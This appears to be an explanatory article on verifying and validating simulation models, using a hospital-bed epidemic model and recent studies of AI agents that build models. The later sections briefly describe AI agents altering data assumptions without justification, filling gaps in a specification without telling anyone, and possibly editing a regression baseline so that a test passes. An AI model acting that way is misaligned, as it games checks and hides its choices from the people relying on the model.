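# Verification and validation of simulation models: structural checks, behavioural tests and review by AI agents

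## What it means to verify and validate a simulation model

A simulation model is a program that imitates a system, such as a factory or an epidemic, so that people can ask what would happen under conditions they have not tried. Law (2022), in *How to Build Valid and Credible Simulation Models*, describes it as a surrogate for experiments on the actual system, which are usually disruptive, too expensive or impossible. A surrogate helps only if it is close enough to the original. Verification means checking that the program correctly implements the intended design and solves its equations properly. Validation means checking that the model represents the real system accurately enough for the decision at hand.

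### Four kinds of model

A stock-and-flow model tracks quantities that accumulate (stocks) and the rates at which they fill and drain (flows). In a reservoir, the stored water is a stock, and the river's inflow and the dam's release are flows. These models belong to system dynamics and treat water, people or money in aggregate.

A discrete-event model moves from one event to the next, such as a car arriving or a light changing. Balci (1998), in *Verification, Validation and Testing*, describes one such model. Drivers were waiting too long at a junction in Blacksburg, Virginia, so the town hired a contractor. The contractor measured the gaps between arriving cars, fitted probability distributions to them, and simulated three timings of the traffic lights, running each simulation 30 times with 10,000 vehicles per run.

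In an agent-based model the program represents every individual separately, with its own attributes and rules of behaviour. A motorway model in which each driver picks a speed and a lane is an example. The modeller therefore needs to know about individuals and how they interact, whereas a system dynamics modeller needs the relations between aggregate factors, a contrast that *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026) draws. (These simulated "agents" have nothing to do with AI agents, which come up below.)

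Physical models use the laws of physics. In a model of a heated room, the temperature rises when the radiator supplies more heat than leaks through the walls, and falls when it supplies less. Engineers often write such models in Modelica, a language in which they state the equations and software solves them.

### A model for deciding on hospital beds

A health authority might use a stock-and-flow model of an epidemic in a town of 100,000 people to decide how many hospital beds to provide. Each person is in exactly one of five stocks: susceptible (S), infectious (I), in hospital (H), recovered (R) or dead (D). The equations give the daily change in each stock.

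| Stock | Change per day | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | dS/dt = −βSI/N | minus new infections |
| Infectious | dI/dt = βSI/N − γI | new infections, minus those whose infectious period ends |
| In hospital | dH/dt = hγI − δH | admissions, minus those who leave hospital |
| Recovered | dR/dt = (1 − h)γI + (1 − m)δH | recoveries at home, plus recoveries in hospital |
| Dead | dD/dt = mδH | deaths in hospital |

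N is the starting population, 100,000. In the infection term βSI/N, each infectious person has β contacts a day that would pass on the disease, and a fraction S/N of those contacts are with someone who can still catch it. The other parameters are γ, the rate at which people stop being infectious; h, the fraction of them who then need a hospital bed; δ, the rate at which patients leave hospital; and m, the fraction of those patients who die.

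As an illustration not based on any particular disease, suppose β is 0.4 per day, γ is 0.2 per day (an average infectious period of five days), h is 3%, δ is 0.1 per day (an average stay of ten days) and m is 15%. The simulation starts with 10 infectious people and everyone else susceptible. The number in hospital peaks at about 700, around day 53. By the end, roughly 80,000 people have had the disease and about 360 have died.

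The authority would act on that figure of 700, which depends on the assumptions that everybody mixes evenly, age makes no difference, recovered people stay immune and nobody dies outside hospital. The equations also put no limit on H, so it counts the people who need a bed, whether or not the town has one.

### Sargent's scheme

The most widely used framework for these checks comes from Robert Sargent, an engineer at Syracuse University who first drew it in 1981 in work for the US Air Force. The version in *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) has three objects. The problem entity is the real or proposed system. The conceptual model is a description of that system in mathematics, logic or diagrams, made for a particular study. The computerised model is the conceptual model running on a computer. In the example above, the town is the problem entity, and the five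 equations and their assumptions are the conceptual model. Sargent attaches one check to each of the three steps between these objects and a fourth to the data.

Conceptual model validation means determining that a model's theories and assumptions are correct and that its representation of the system is reasonable for the model's purpose. This can be done without a computer. For the hospital-bed model, someone who knows the disease would have to judge whether it is acceptable to assume that people mix evenly and to use the same hospitalisation fraction for children and 80-year-olds.

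Computerised model verification checks that the program correctly implements the model's description. Suppose the programmer enters the average stay, 10 days, where the program expects the discharge rate, 0.1 per day. The program still runs, the town's population still adds up, and an accurate solver gives a peak of about 9 beds. This is an ordinary mistake. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) built two small factory models by hand as a baseline for AI agents, and the first author entered an average time in a field meant for a rate in each of his own models.

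According to Sargent, much of the testing takes place during operational validation. The modellers run the program and judge whether its output is accurate enough across the full range of conditions the model has to cover. They compare the output with the real system if they can observe it. Otherwise, they explore the model's behaviour and compare it with that of other models, but Sargent warns that they usually cannot reach very high confidence this way. A poor result may come from a fault in any earlier stage, so the modellers still have to find its source.

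Data validity means that the data for building, testing and running the model are adequate and correct. Sargent notes that many people leave it out of model validation, although data problems are often why validation attempts fail. For example, when a hospital calculates the average length of stay early in an outbreak, it includes only patients who have already left, so the average is too short. In the hospital model, if the true average is 15 days rather than 10, the same correct program gives a peak of about 900 beds.

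Sargent says the team should verify and validate a model again after every change. Teams usually develop several versions before one is satisfactory.

Older writing needs careful reading because authors used to swap the terms "verification" and "validation". In *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, Sargent and Balci (2017) point to a well-known 1967 article that has "verification" in its title but is about validation. They trace the present meanings to a 1968 paper by Fishman and Kiviat. In Balci's 1998 chapter, verification is about building the model right, and validation is about building the right model.

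### Passing one check and failing another

In *From Manufacturing Event Logs to Simulation*, Reider, Döring and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents turn the event log of a small demonstration factory into a discrete-event model. The researchers then assessed the model under Sargent's headings. This example shows why the four checks need separate names.

One of their three recordings covers 18 workpieces over about 53 minutes. The agents passed the data check because they had identified the right columns in the log and their processing times matched statistics the researchers had extracted independently. The model also passed verification, a structured walkthrough of the code in which the researchers confirmed that the machines, failure rates and queueing discipline were correct. But when they ran the model over the same 53 minutes, it completed all 18 workpieces, while the real factory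 had completed 3.

Reider and colleagues traced the error to the arrivals. The agents had shortened the gaps between arriving workpieces by a quarter without justification, and had put workpieces cut off by the end of the recording into the arrival schedule. This looks mostly like a fault in what Sargent calls the conceptual model, which the code implemented faithfully. Reading the code against the agents' own design could not expose it, nor could comparing processing times, which were fine. Throughput was six times too high, although the average time a workpiece spent in the system was only 2.8% off.

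This was a single run on one recording, and the model's throughput on the other two recordings was within 4% of the real figure, so the result is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. But it shows that a model with good parameters and correct code can still give a useless answer.

### Valid for what?

Sargent's definition of validation requires "a satisfactory range of accuracy consistent with the intended application". The intended application is the most important part of this definition. If a model is to answer several questions, its users have to determine its validity for each of them, and a model may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. In *Principles of Verification, Validation, Quality Assurance, and Certification of M&S Applications*, Balci again uses the example of traffic lights, where passing tests for the evening rush hour is no reason to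 trust a model for the morning one. Balci prefers the term "sufficiently valid" to "valid".

How accurate a model must be depends on the decision it informs. Law describes a US Air Force study of how logistics policies would affect the share of time bombers were available to fly. Over nine months the real figure had been 0.9, and the model gave 0.873. The Air Force accepted the difference because 0.873 would still have left enough bombers for the missions. If the question had been whether a new policy raises availability by one percentage point, an error of nearly three points would look much worse, unless it was the same under the old and new policies and cancelled out.

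Errors often cancel when a model is used to compare alternatives, so a model that predicts poorly can still be useful for choosing between them. The textbook passage *8.2.2 Model Accuracy* gives a deliberately exaggerated example in which a model is wrong by a factor of two on its main measure but still ranks the alternatives correctly, provided the factor stays constant. A health authority could use a hospital-bed model with that error to find out which of two vaccination plans needs fewer beds, but not to decide how many beds to buy.

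A modeller first has to establish what the user intends to use the model for. Law describes a military analyst who worked for several months without speaking to the general who had asked for the study. The general said, "That's not the problem I'm interested in," and left five minutes into the final briefing.

Testing can build confidence in a model but cannot prove it true, and Sargent expects each further gain in confidence to cost more and be worth less to the user. People's confidence in a model is also a poor guide to how much confidence it deserves. Law distinguishes validity from credibility, which a model has when decision-makers accept it as correct. An impressive 3-D animation can make a model credible even when its assumptions are wrong in ways the animation doesn't show.

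### Two ways to be wrong

Rejecting a valid simulation model is a type I error, and accepting an invalid one is a type II error. In 1981, Balci and Sargent called the probability of a type I error the model builder's risk and the probability of a type II error the model user's risk.

The second error, accepting an unsound model, is usually more serious. According to Balci's *Principles*, rejecting a sound model needlessly raises the cost of development, while accepting an unsound one can be catastrophic when critical decisions depend on it. If the authority rejects a correct hospital model, the builders spend a few more weeks on it. If it accepts a model that gives 350 beds when the town will need 700, half the patients will have no bed at the peak. The second error is also harder to correct, because the people who receive an accepted model have stopped checking it, while those who get a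 rejected model back will re-examine it and may discover that it was right.

This is not always true, though. The authority must provide some number of beds whether or not it has a model, and if a false rejection leaves it guessing during an outbreak, the extra weeks of delay are harmful.

In the test Sargent describes, the starting hypothesis is that the model is valid, so the customary 5% significance level limits only the builder's risk, which is that a valid model is rejected. The user's risk, that an invalid model is accepted, depends on how much data there is. With only a handful of observations, a bad model can pass easily because the sample is too small to provide strong evidence against it. Sargent considers the user's risk extremely important and says it must be kept small, so anyone running the test has to consider both errors.

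### When AI agents build the models

AI agents, which are large language models that work over many steps with tools such as a code runner or a simulator, can now produce working models in minutes. On two small factory tasks that Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira also did by hand, they needed 12 to 14.5 minutes and the agent about a minute and a half. Most, but not all, of the agent's models were valid. Some work takes longer, and the agents of Reider and colleagues took about two hours to get from a raw log to a model. Agents also build physical models in Modelica, as in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026), and run epidemic models from requests in plain language. Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani (2026) present a framework for such requests in *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents*, but caution that "reliability is not automatic". The time needed to build a model is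 falling much faster than the time needed to check it. Writing code faster doesn't speed up collecting discharge records or asking a doctor who needs a bed, and a model that an agent writes from scratch is new software that nobody has tested. Checking therefore takes up a larger share of the work, and the remaining errors are often hard to notice because the model builds and runs normally but gives the wrong answer.

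## Setting the acceptance criteria before testing

Acceptance criteria are the conditions a simulation model has to meet before anyone relies on it. They need to be statements that could turn out false, such as "the model's peak is within 10% of the peak the hospital recorded in the last outbreak". A question like "How many hospital beds will the town need?" is not enough to test a model, because a peak of 700 beds and a peak of 70 would both answer it.

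### From a question to a test

Setting the criteria starts with the decision the model will support. Law asks for a list of the specific questions the model is to answer, because without one nobody can tell how much detail the model needs. In a handbook on its modelling standard, NASA (2026) recommends writing a short statement of intended use at the beginning, and suggests adding the uses to avoid. For the hospital model, the statement could read: "to decide how many staffed general beds to provide for the worst day of the epidemic; not for intensive care or school closures".

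The next step is to identify the outputs on which the decision depends. The authority needs the peak number of patients, the approximate time of the peak and, for ordering supplies, total admissions. The model also computes deaths, but if the decision doesn't depend on them, they need no criterion, and a good match on deaths shouldn't later count in the model's favour.

The team then sets the range of conditions the model must cover, such as how contagious the disease might be and how long patients might stay. Sargent treats a model as invalid if it is too inaccurate under any one set of conditions in its intended range, and passing tests at many points does not guarantee that the model is accurate at the points in between. A wide range therefore takes more testing, so a team should claim only the range it needs.

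The decision should also determine how much error is acceptable. Suppose the authority plans for 700 beds and can open 80 more in a nearby clinic at a week's notice. The town then has enough beds for a peak of up to 780 patients, so one limit is that the model's peak may be at most about 10% too low. Another is that the date of the peak may be wrong by at most a week, because with a larger error the clinic may open too late.

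Finally, the team writes all this down. Sargent wants the accuracy limits fixed, and a minimum set of tests agreed between the modellers and the sponsor, before development starts or very early in it. NASA requires the written record for models that support critical decisions. The project defines the criteria and a separate technical authority approves them.

### Why the limits come first

A team that sees the results before setting its criteria can choose among many outputs, periods and measures of error, some of which will make the model look good. If a bad model has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent comparisons, the chance that it passes at least one is 67%. Even the factory model that Reider and colleagues tested would have looked accurate if judged only on the average time a workpiece spent in the system. A team may choose such a criterion afterwards without being dishonest,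 because by then it has spent its budget and welcomes a reason to accept the model.

Law's account of a paper-pulp plant shows how hard such cases are to judge. Managers wanted a third machine, and the modellers first simulated the existing two. The model's throughput was within about 1% of the real figures, but its utilisation figures were off by 2% for one machine and 11% for the other. Law attributes these errors to an operator who did not follow company policy. That explanation may well be right, and throughput was probably what mattered for the purchase. But Law doesn't mention any error limit set beforehand, so a reader can't tell whether the 11% error would have counted as a failure if nobody had found an explanation.

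There seems to be no study of how often criteria drift this way in simulation projects, so the case for fixing them early rests mainly on the argument above. Fixing them early also means the builder knows what to aim for. In one experiment, described later, stating a threshold improved the models delivered.

Criteria can still change for good reasons. Law notes that decision-makers often understand their problem better as a study goes on. When the team changes a criterion, it should record the date, the reason and whether it had already seen results. If it loosens a limit after a failed test, it should test the model again on data the team has not yet seen.

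### How much rigour the decision calls for

A model used to decide how many hospital beds to buy needs more testing than a classroom model of an epidemic. The best-known method for deciding how much testing a model needs is V&V 40, a standard for medical devices from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which now calls it VVUQ 40. According to Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues, disagreement about how much evidence was enough to validate a model had held back the use of models in regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration and ASME therefore developed a framework with device companies and software providers.

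The framework assesses model risk through two judgements, the model's influence (how much the decision relies on it compared with other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision. ASME (2026), in the brochure for its standards portfolio, says that a model's credibility should be in proportion to both. In ASME's published example, a model identifies which size of tibial tray, a part of an artificial knee, is likely to perform worst in a fatigue test, so that engineers can test that size physically. The physical test limits the model's influence, but if the model picks the wrong size, the weakest tray may never be tested. CMAC's *Stage 3*, guidance on model risk that also draws on pharmaceutical rules, uses the same two judgements to set the scope of verification and validation. Setting the requirements before running anything also limits the amount of work, as NAFEMS, an association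 for engineering simulation, points out.

NASA developed its own standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The current version, NASA-STD-7009B (NASA, 2024), grades a model's influence from 1 (negligible) to 5 (the model is the only information available) and its consequence from I (negligible) to V (catastrophic, which includes death and permanent disability). A five-by-five grid turns the two grades into green, yellow or red. If a model is red, the project should follow the whole standard. If it is yellow, the project's management and technical authority decide whether to do so. A shortage of hospital beds can kill people, so the hospital model's consequence grade is V. That makes it red if its influence is 3 or more, and yellow otherwise.

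NASA then grades the evidence from 0 to 4 on eleven factors. Five concern the model's development: the origin of the data, verification, validation, technical review and process management. Six concern a particular use of the model: how well that use matches what the model was built for, the origin of the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty, how well the analysts know which inputs the results are sensitive to, and again technical review and process management. The levels for validation, abridged here, show how demanding the scale is.

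| Level | What NASA asks for | Possible evidence for the hospital model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All outputs match the real system in its operating environment, over the full range | Records from this town across the whole range of epidemics |
| 3 | All important outputs match the real system in a representative environment, over much of the range | Several earlier outbreaks in this town |
| 2 | Some important outputs match a representative system | An outbreak in a similar town |
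| 1 | The conceptual model is sound and addresses the problem | Experts have accepted the equations and assumptions |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | None |

For a new disease, level 2 may be the highest a model can reach before the epidemic arrives. NASA warns against combining the grades. Averaging them would let flawless code make up for missing data.

In the current version of NASA's framework, each project defines its acceptance criteria, including the minimum level for each activity, and has them approved. NAFEMS's *I have not failed. I've just found 10,000 ways that won't work* says that V&V 40 leaves the judgement of risk to each organisation, while NASA prescribes a level for each activity at each level of risk. That description of NASA doesn't fit the current version. Both frameworks leave the difficult decision of how much evidence is enough to the people responsible.

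### Checking the request

Errors in the written request pass into everything built from it. Before anyone writes code, the team should list what the request leaves ambiguous, which rules are missing and where the data conflict. For example, the request "Tell us how many beds we need" does not distinguish staffed beds from physical ones, and it gives no rule for what happens when the hospital is full. The team can leave that rule out if the model only measures demand, but not if someone later uses the model to estimate deaths.

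Simple arithmetic is enough to find some of the contradictions. In a steady period, the number of patients in hospital equals daily admissions times the average stay. If the hospital reports 20 admissions a day, an average stay of 10 days and 260 patients, one of the figures is wrong or means something else, because the first two give 200 patients. Each item on the list needs either an answer from a named person or a written assumption. An AI agent can fill all these gaps without telling anyone. Misread specifications are discussed below with the other faults of AI-built models.

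People who know the system then review the assumptions. Law recommends recording the assumptions in a document and holding a structured walkthrough of it before programming begins. The analyst projects the document on a screen and goes through it point by point, moving on only when everyone in the room agrees that the point is correct and suitably detailed. Law sends the document out in advance but doesn't accept written comments as a substitute for the meeting, since busy people may not read it carefully. At one walkthrough for a transport model, the experts found that a significant percentage of the assumptions supplied by the client's head office were wrong, so the team collected new information and held a second walkthrough. Law thinks this kind of walkthrough may be the most important validation technique for a system that does not exist yet.

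Experts can only judge assumptions they understand, so the modeller has to explain what the equations imply in terms the experts use. In the hospital model, a constant discharge rate of 0.1 per day implies that about one patient in ten leaves within a day and one in twenty stays longer than 30 days. A ward doctor can say at once whether that is plausible, though few doctors will object if they are shown only the term δH.

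When a model comes without such a document, as may happen with code from an AI agent, a language model can help reconstruct one. Neykova and Groen (2025), in *Reversed Model Verification by Inferring Conceptual Models from Simulation Code*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the 5,000 lines of Flee, a program that simulates how refugees move, and asked for diagrams of how it works. One diagram laid out how simulated refugees weigh possible routes, which the closest published flowchart shows as a single box. The three diagrams also contained four wrong arrows and four wrong labels. The test covered only one program, which the researchers knew well enough to spot the mistakes, and newer language models may do better. An expert who finds something odd in such a diagram still has to check whether the fault is in the code or in the diagram.

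### Checking the input data

Much of the work of checking input data can be automated. *Model input verification of large scale simulations* (Neykova and Groen, 2025) describes a tool that tests input files against written rules. The simplest rules apply to a single column. For example, a population must be a non-negative number. Other rules connect columns or files. In Flee, a conflict zone must have inhabitants, and a border closure must refer to a country in the list of locations. Dates must fall within the simulated period, and the populations of separate places must add up to the total.

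Some errors can be found only by comparing the data with an outside source. Flee's developers, for example, have occasionally entered the coordinates of a place with the same name in another country. A range check accepts such coordinates because they are valid numbers, so finding the mistake requires a map.

Writing the rules is tedious, and language models look useful for it. In the migration case they inferred 22 of the 23 rules the developers had written, found errors in existing rules and proposed valid new ones. The developers still have to check the proposals, because a plausible rule can be too loose or reject good data.

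Data can pass every test of type and range and still be wrong. Law describes a car factory whose maintenance department reported its machines as more reliable than they were, to make itself look good. In other factories, the recorded times between breakdowns include hours when the machine was switched off. Law recommends understanding the process that produced the data. When an oil company supplied 857 tanker-loading times, one of them far larger than the rest, someone who had worked on the loading recognised it as a recording error. Sargent advises investigating every outlier and, if it is correct, building its cause into the model.

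### The criteria for the hospital-bed model

The table below lists acceptance criteria for the hospital model. It draws on the *Context of Use Table*, a one-page form for recording the question, the model's influence, the consequence of an error and the validation plan. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many staffed general beds does the town need on the worst day? | The authority must order beds |
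| Influence and consequence | Main evidence; patients could die | Red on NASA's grid |
| Conditions | β from 0.3 to 0.5 per day; 1–5% of cases need a bed; average stay 7–15 days | The plausible range for this disease |
| Peak occupancy | Within 10% of the recorded peak, and never more than 80 beds below it | The clinic has 80 reserve beds |
| Day of the peak | Within 7 days | The clinic needs a week to open |
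| Total admissions | Within 10% | Supplies; also exposes a correct peak that results from two errors cancelling |
| Deaths | No limit | Not used in the decision |
| Calculation error | Halving the time step changes the peak by less than 1% | Leaves nearly all the tolerance for other errors |
| Input data | No discharge before admission; average stay includes patients still in hospital; admissions times stay within 5% of the patient count in steady periods | Errors in the stay feed directly into the peak |
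| Comparison data | Daily records of two earlier outbreaks, not used to set parameters | An independent test |
| Rule | One missed limit under any tested condition means rejection for that condition | Prevents choosing the best result |
| Agreed by | The authority and the modellers, dated before the first run | Prevents drift |

Meeting every line would not amount to formal approval, which is a separate decision.

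When writing the page, the team may find that it cannot meet its own criteria. In this model the number in hospital is proportional to h, the fraction of cases who need a bed. If the true value is 3.3% and the team uses 3%, this error alone takes up almost the whole tolerance for the peak. To estimate a fraction near 3% to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, the team would have to follow about 12,400 infected people. An error of 10% in β has a larger effect, changing the peak number of infectious people by more than a fifth.

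A town of 100,000 will not have 12,400 documented cases before its epidemic starts. The authority could use national data, if the town's population is similar enough, or accept less certainty and keep more beds in reserve. By following 3,100 people, it could estimate the fraction to within 20%, and it would then need a reserve of about 140 beds instead of 80 to cover that one source of error.

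## Checking equations, units and code

A team can find many faults in a simulation model before running it by comparing its equations, parameters and code with the conceptual model that the experts have reviewed. A program that builds and runs may still contain most of its faults.

### Equations, parameters and boundary

The reviewer matches each term in the equations to the statement in the conceptual model that it implements. In the hospital model, the term hγI means that a fraction h of the people who stop being infectious go into hospital. If the doctors had said that patients are admitted halfway through their infectious period, the term would be wrong, but the reviewer couldn't tell from the algebra alone. Any term with no matching statement is an assumption nobody has reviewed. The reviewer also checks that each statement has a matching term, to find anything the programmer left out.

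Each parameter should correspond to something measurable, at least in principle. The hospital's records give δ and m, and studies of infected people give γ. Nobody observes the contact rate β directly, but it affects how fast cases grow. Early in the epidemic, the number of infectious people grows at a rate of β − γ, or 0.2 per day, so it doubles about every three and a half days. If reported cases double every ten days, at least one of the two parameters is wrong for this disease. An "adjustment factor" of 0.83 that has no meaning outside the model usually means that someone added it to make the model fit the data.

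The model boundary separates what the model calculates from what it takes as given or leaves out. The hospital model takes β as given, but in a real epidemic people may stay at home once they hear of deaths, which lowers β. A bed planner may accept that omission because it leads to too many beds rather than too few, but someone studying school closures could not. The boundary can also leave out people the hospital serves. If the hospital also serves 30,000 people outside the town, and they have a similar epidemic at the same time, the peak will be about 900 patients instead of 700.

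### Units

A units check, also called a dimensional consistency check, tests whether a model's equations treat units consistently. Only quantities with the same unit can be added, subtracted or compared. Units multiply and divide along with the numbers. Both sides of an equation must have the same unit, so in a stock-and-flow model every flow must be in the stock's unit per unit of time.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients who stay five days on average. The discharge rate is 100 patients / 5 days = 20 patients per day. A modeller who multiplies instead gets 100 patients × 5 days = 500 patient-days. Patient-days measure an amount of care, so they can't be subtracted from admissions per day. Software that tracks units rejects the equation before the model runs. Without that check, the software would treat 500 as the number of discharges per day, which would empty the hospital in about five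 hours.

The same check works on longer terms. The units of βSI/N are (1/day) × people × people / people, which gives people per day, as it should. If the programmer forgets to divide by N, the result is in people squared per day, and the term fails the check.

Software can check only the units it is given. In the earlier mix-up of average stay and discharge rate, a field that accepts a bare number will label the entry "10 per day" and miss the error. The check works if the programmer has to type the unit, as in "10 days". Some tools compare only the kind of quantity (a length, a time, a rate) and not the unit, so they will accept an hourly rate in place of a daily one, an error by a factor of 24.

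Many wrong equations have consistent units, so somebody has to read the equations to find those mistakes. If the programmer swaps h and 1 − h, both pure numbers, 97% of cases go into hospital instead of 3%, and the peak rises from 700 patients to more than 22,000. Writing δI for δH, or a plus for a minus, also leaves the units unchanged.

### Connections and code review

The reviewer then checks how the parts connect. Each flow should leave and enter the correct stocks. A flow that leaves one stock without entering another removes people from the model, an error that the balance checks in the next section also detect. In a queueing model, every route should lead to a station that exists, customers should be able to reach and leave every station, and the probabilities of the routes out of each station should sum to one.

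In a code review, a second person compares the program with the equations. The most useful places to look are those the equations don't cover, such as default values, limits and the order of calculations. For example, within a time step, a program may subtract new infections from S, then recalculate the infections from the smaller S before adding them to I. It then adds fewer people to I than it removed from S, even though each line looks like a correct copy of its equation. Another common fault is a parameter lookup that returns zero when it can't find the name, so a spelling mistake switches off part of the model.

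Reviewing code takes time, and with AI-written models the reviewer may have to start again for each version. Monks, Harper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks into verifiable simulation models* that a language model asked repeatedly to program the same simulation can write materially different programs.

### Restricted formats

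One way to reduce this work is to have the language model fill in an intermediate representation instead of writing free-form code. This representation is a structured description of the simulation model that comes between the request and the runnable program. A schema specifies which fields the description must contain, what type of value goes in each, and which values are allowed. The description is easier for people to read than code, and software can check it against the schema in a fraction of a second.

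Monks and colleagues built such a system for drawings of queueing networks. A language model that can read images describes the drawing under fixed headings, and another turns the description into a data file listing the stations, staff, time distributions and routes. Software checks that the fields have the right types, that each distribution is on the allowed list and has valid parameters, and that the routing probabilities out of each station sum to one. If a check fails, the language model receives the error message and tries again, up to four times. In the last step, a program called an adapter uses fixed rules rather than a language model to translate the file into a model for Ciw, an existing queueing simulator, so the same file always produces the same model.

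The researchers ran the system 50 times on each of eight drawings, without human help. It produced the right model in 388 of the 400 runs. All 400 runs finished, so the 12 wrong models had passed every automatic check. The main source of error was misreading the drawing, particularly arrows that loop back to an earlier station. A misread arrow produces a file that describes a different network but still has valid fields and probabilities that sum to one. The system got the hardest drawing, a hand-drawn network of ten stations, right in 45 of 50 runs.

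Monks and colleagues therefore want a person to inspect the description, or a diagram that the software draws from the file, before anyone uses the model. They also suggest running the system twice and asking for human review when the two models differ, which would work well unless both runs make the same mistake. The format also has no fields for priorities, staff schedules, batches or shared resources, so it can't represent a ward that admits emergencies first. A file that left out that rule would still be valid.

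The adapter also shows how a component library helps, since other people have tested Ciw and the generated file only configures it. Modelica users get a similar benefit from libraries of pumps, pipes and walls. The connectors have types, so the software prevents users from joining a heat connector to an electrical one. The reviewer no longer has to check the equations inside each component, but still has to check that it is the right component, that its parameters are right, and that the model stays within the range its makers tested.

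A format can also fix the connections between components before the code is written. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses DEVS (Discrete Event System Specification), in which components exchange messages only through declared ports. A language model first plans the components and writes a contract for each one, specifying its ports, message formats, variables and timing. In one example, a sender transmits data packets and waits for acknowledgements, and its acknowledgement port accepts only messages containing a single bit. The language model then writes each component separately. Names in the code sometimes differ from the plan, so the system summarises the actual interface of each finished component before writing the code that joins them.

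The researchers scored the resulting programs on seven systems in two ways. The operational score is the share of test runs in which the program finishes in time and writes a log of events in the required format. The behavioural score measures how many of the rules taken from the description the log satisfies, for example that the sender never moves on to the next packet before receiving a valid acknowledgement. With GPT-5.2 the two scores were 0.90 and 0.87. With a much weaker language model, Llama-4-17B, they were 1.0 and 0.31, so every test run finished in time and produced a log in the required format, but the logs broke most of the rules.

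It is unclear whether the format made the models better. OpenHands, a general coding agent, scored 0.91 on behaviour with GPT-5.2 without using the planning stage or running its code. The format can also lower scores. When the researchers told the language model GLM-4.7 to write DEVS code in one go, its operational score fell from 0.74 to 0.45, and it rose to 0.95 only with the planning stage. The format more clearly helps with finding faults. Chen and colleagues inspected the failures by hand and found that the remaining errors were mostly inside single components, such as a missed special case or an output sent at the wrong point in the simulation cycle. The researchers also wrote very strict descriptions of the seven systems, so the scores are weak evidence of how the method would handle a vague request.

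*Code-First System Dynamics* (Alexander, 2026) proposes a coding standard for system dynamics models instead of a separate file. The language model writes Python, but has to declare stocks, flows and parameters in a fixed way, with their units. Software can then parse the code without running it, extract the model's structure and draw the stock-and-flow diagram. The proposed checks test whether flows connect valid stocks, feedback loops are properly defined and units are consistent, and are followed by a baseline run. Alexander, who works for the modelling firm Veydra, tried the standard on three textbook models (a bathtub, an epidemic and the spread of a new product), and all three passed.

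Alexander reports no tests on deliberately broken models, so the trial doesn't show how many faults the checks would catch. The bathtub model gives some reason to doubt them. Its drain flow is a base rate plus a term that depends on the water level. The code keeps this flow from going negative but doesn't limit it to the water left in the bath. With a base rate of 5 litres a minute and the tap closed, an empty bath would contain minus 5 litres after a minute. A human reviewer would have found this at once, because a comment in the code acknowledges the simplification. Alexander warns that a model isn't necessarily correct just because software can recover its structure.

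*ChatXmile* (2026) presents a similar loop for XMILE, the standard file format for exchanging system dynamics models. A language model writes or revises the file, then rule-based software checks its format, units and structure, does a trial run, and returns any error messages to the language model. When the file passes, the system produces a simulator that the user can use to test extreme conditions and check whether the time step is small enough. The developers demonstrated the system on six cases and do not regard it as a replacement for broader validation.

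### Comparing the program with known answers

A program can contain the right equations and still solve them badly. Numerical verification checks for this, mainly by running the program on problems with known answers.

Some models have closed-form solutions, which a formula gives directly. In the hospital model, if almost everyone is susceptible at the start, the fraction z of the population that has had the disease by the end satisfies z = 1 − e^(−(β/γ)z). With β/γ = 2, z is 0.797, so the program should report about 79,700 infections and, if 3% × 15% of those infected die, about 359 deaths. The number of people infectious at the same time should peak at N × (1 − (1 + ln 2)/2), or about 15,300.

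These are good tests of the infection equations, but none of them involves δ, so a program with a discharge rate of 10 per day instead of 0.1 would pass all three. To test the hospital equation, the team can switch off admissions and start with 100 patients. After ten days, 100 × e^(−1), or about 36.8, should remain, while the faulty program would have none left.

Monks and colleagues compared one of their generated models with the exact solution for a three-station queueing network. If the times between arrivals and the service times are exponentially distributed, a single server busy a fraction ρ of the time has an average queue of ρ²/(1 − ρ). At the busiest station ρ was 0.75, so the average queue should be 2.25. The average over 100 simulation runs was 2.26, and none of the nine measures differed significantly from its exact value.

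Most models have no closed-form solution to check a program against. The method of manufactured solutions provides one. The tester picks a function, works out what input would make it the exact solution, runs the program with that input and checks whether the output matches the function. For the hospital equation dH/dt = a(t) − 0.1H, where a(t) is admissions, the tester might choose H = t². The left side is then 2t, so admissions must be a(t) = 2t + 0.1t². After ten days the program should give 100 patients.

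Euler's method, the simplest solver, treats the rates as constant during each time step. Using it, the program gives 93.5 patients for a step of one day, 96.8 for half a day and 98.4 for a quarter of a day. The correct answer is 100, so the error halves each time, as it should with Euler's method. If the programmer had mistyped 0.1 as 0.11 in the program, the results would approach 97.4 instead as the step shrank. The chosen function doesn't have to be realistic, because the test only checks whether the program solves its equations, not whether they are the right equations.

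To repeat a run exactly, testers of models with random events need to start the random number generator from a fixed seed, so that it produces the same sequence each time. They can then predict which packets Chen and colleagues' data link should lose. Each channel keeps a number x, replaces it with the last two digits of 17x + 11 whenever a packet arrives, and loses the packet if the new number is below 10. Starting from 42, the numbers are 25, 36, 23 and 2, so a correct program loses the fourth packet and none before it.

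Fixed seeds also make regression baselines practical. A baseline is a saved set of results from an accepted version of the model. After every code change, the team reruns the model with the same inputs and seeds and has to explain any difference larger than rounding error. A harmless change in the order in which the program draws random numbers will alter every result, and the team then has to compare averages over many runs. A baseline also preserves any errors in the accepted version. If that version gave 9 beds when the correct figure was 700, the test will fail when someone fixes the error. An AI agent that edits the code should not be able to edit the baseline, because it could then make the test pass by saving the new results.

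### Refining the time step or mesh

Solvers for continuous models divide time into steps, and models of solid objects or fluids also divide space into a mesh of small elements. Each division introduces an error that should shrink as the steps or elements get smaller. The team estimates this error without knowing the exact answer by running the model at three different step or element sizes.

Call the results f3 for the coarsest run, f2 for the middle one and f1 for the finest, and let r be the factor by which the step shrinks each time. If the error is proportional to the step size raised to a power p, then f3 − f2 is r^p times as large as f2 − f1. Solving for p gives the observed order of accuracy:

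p = ln((f3 − f2)/(f2 − f1)) / ln r

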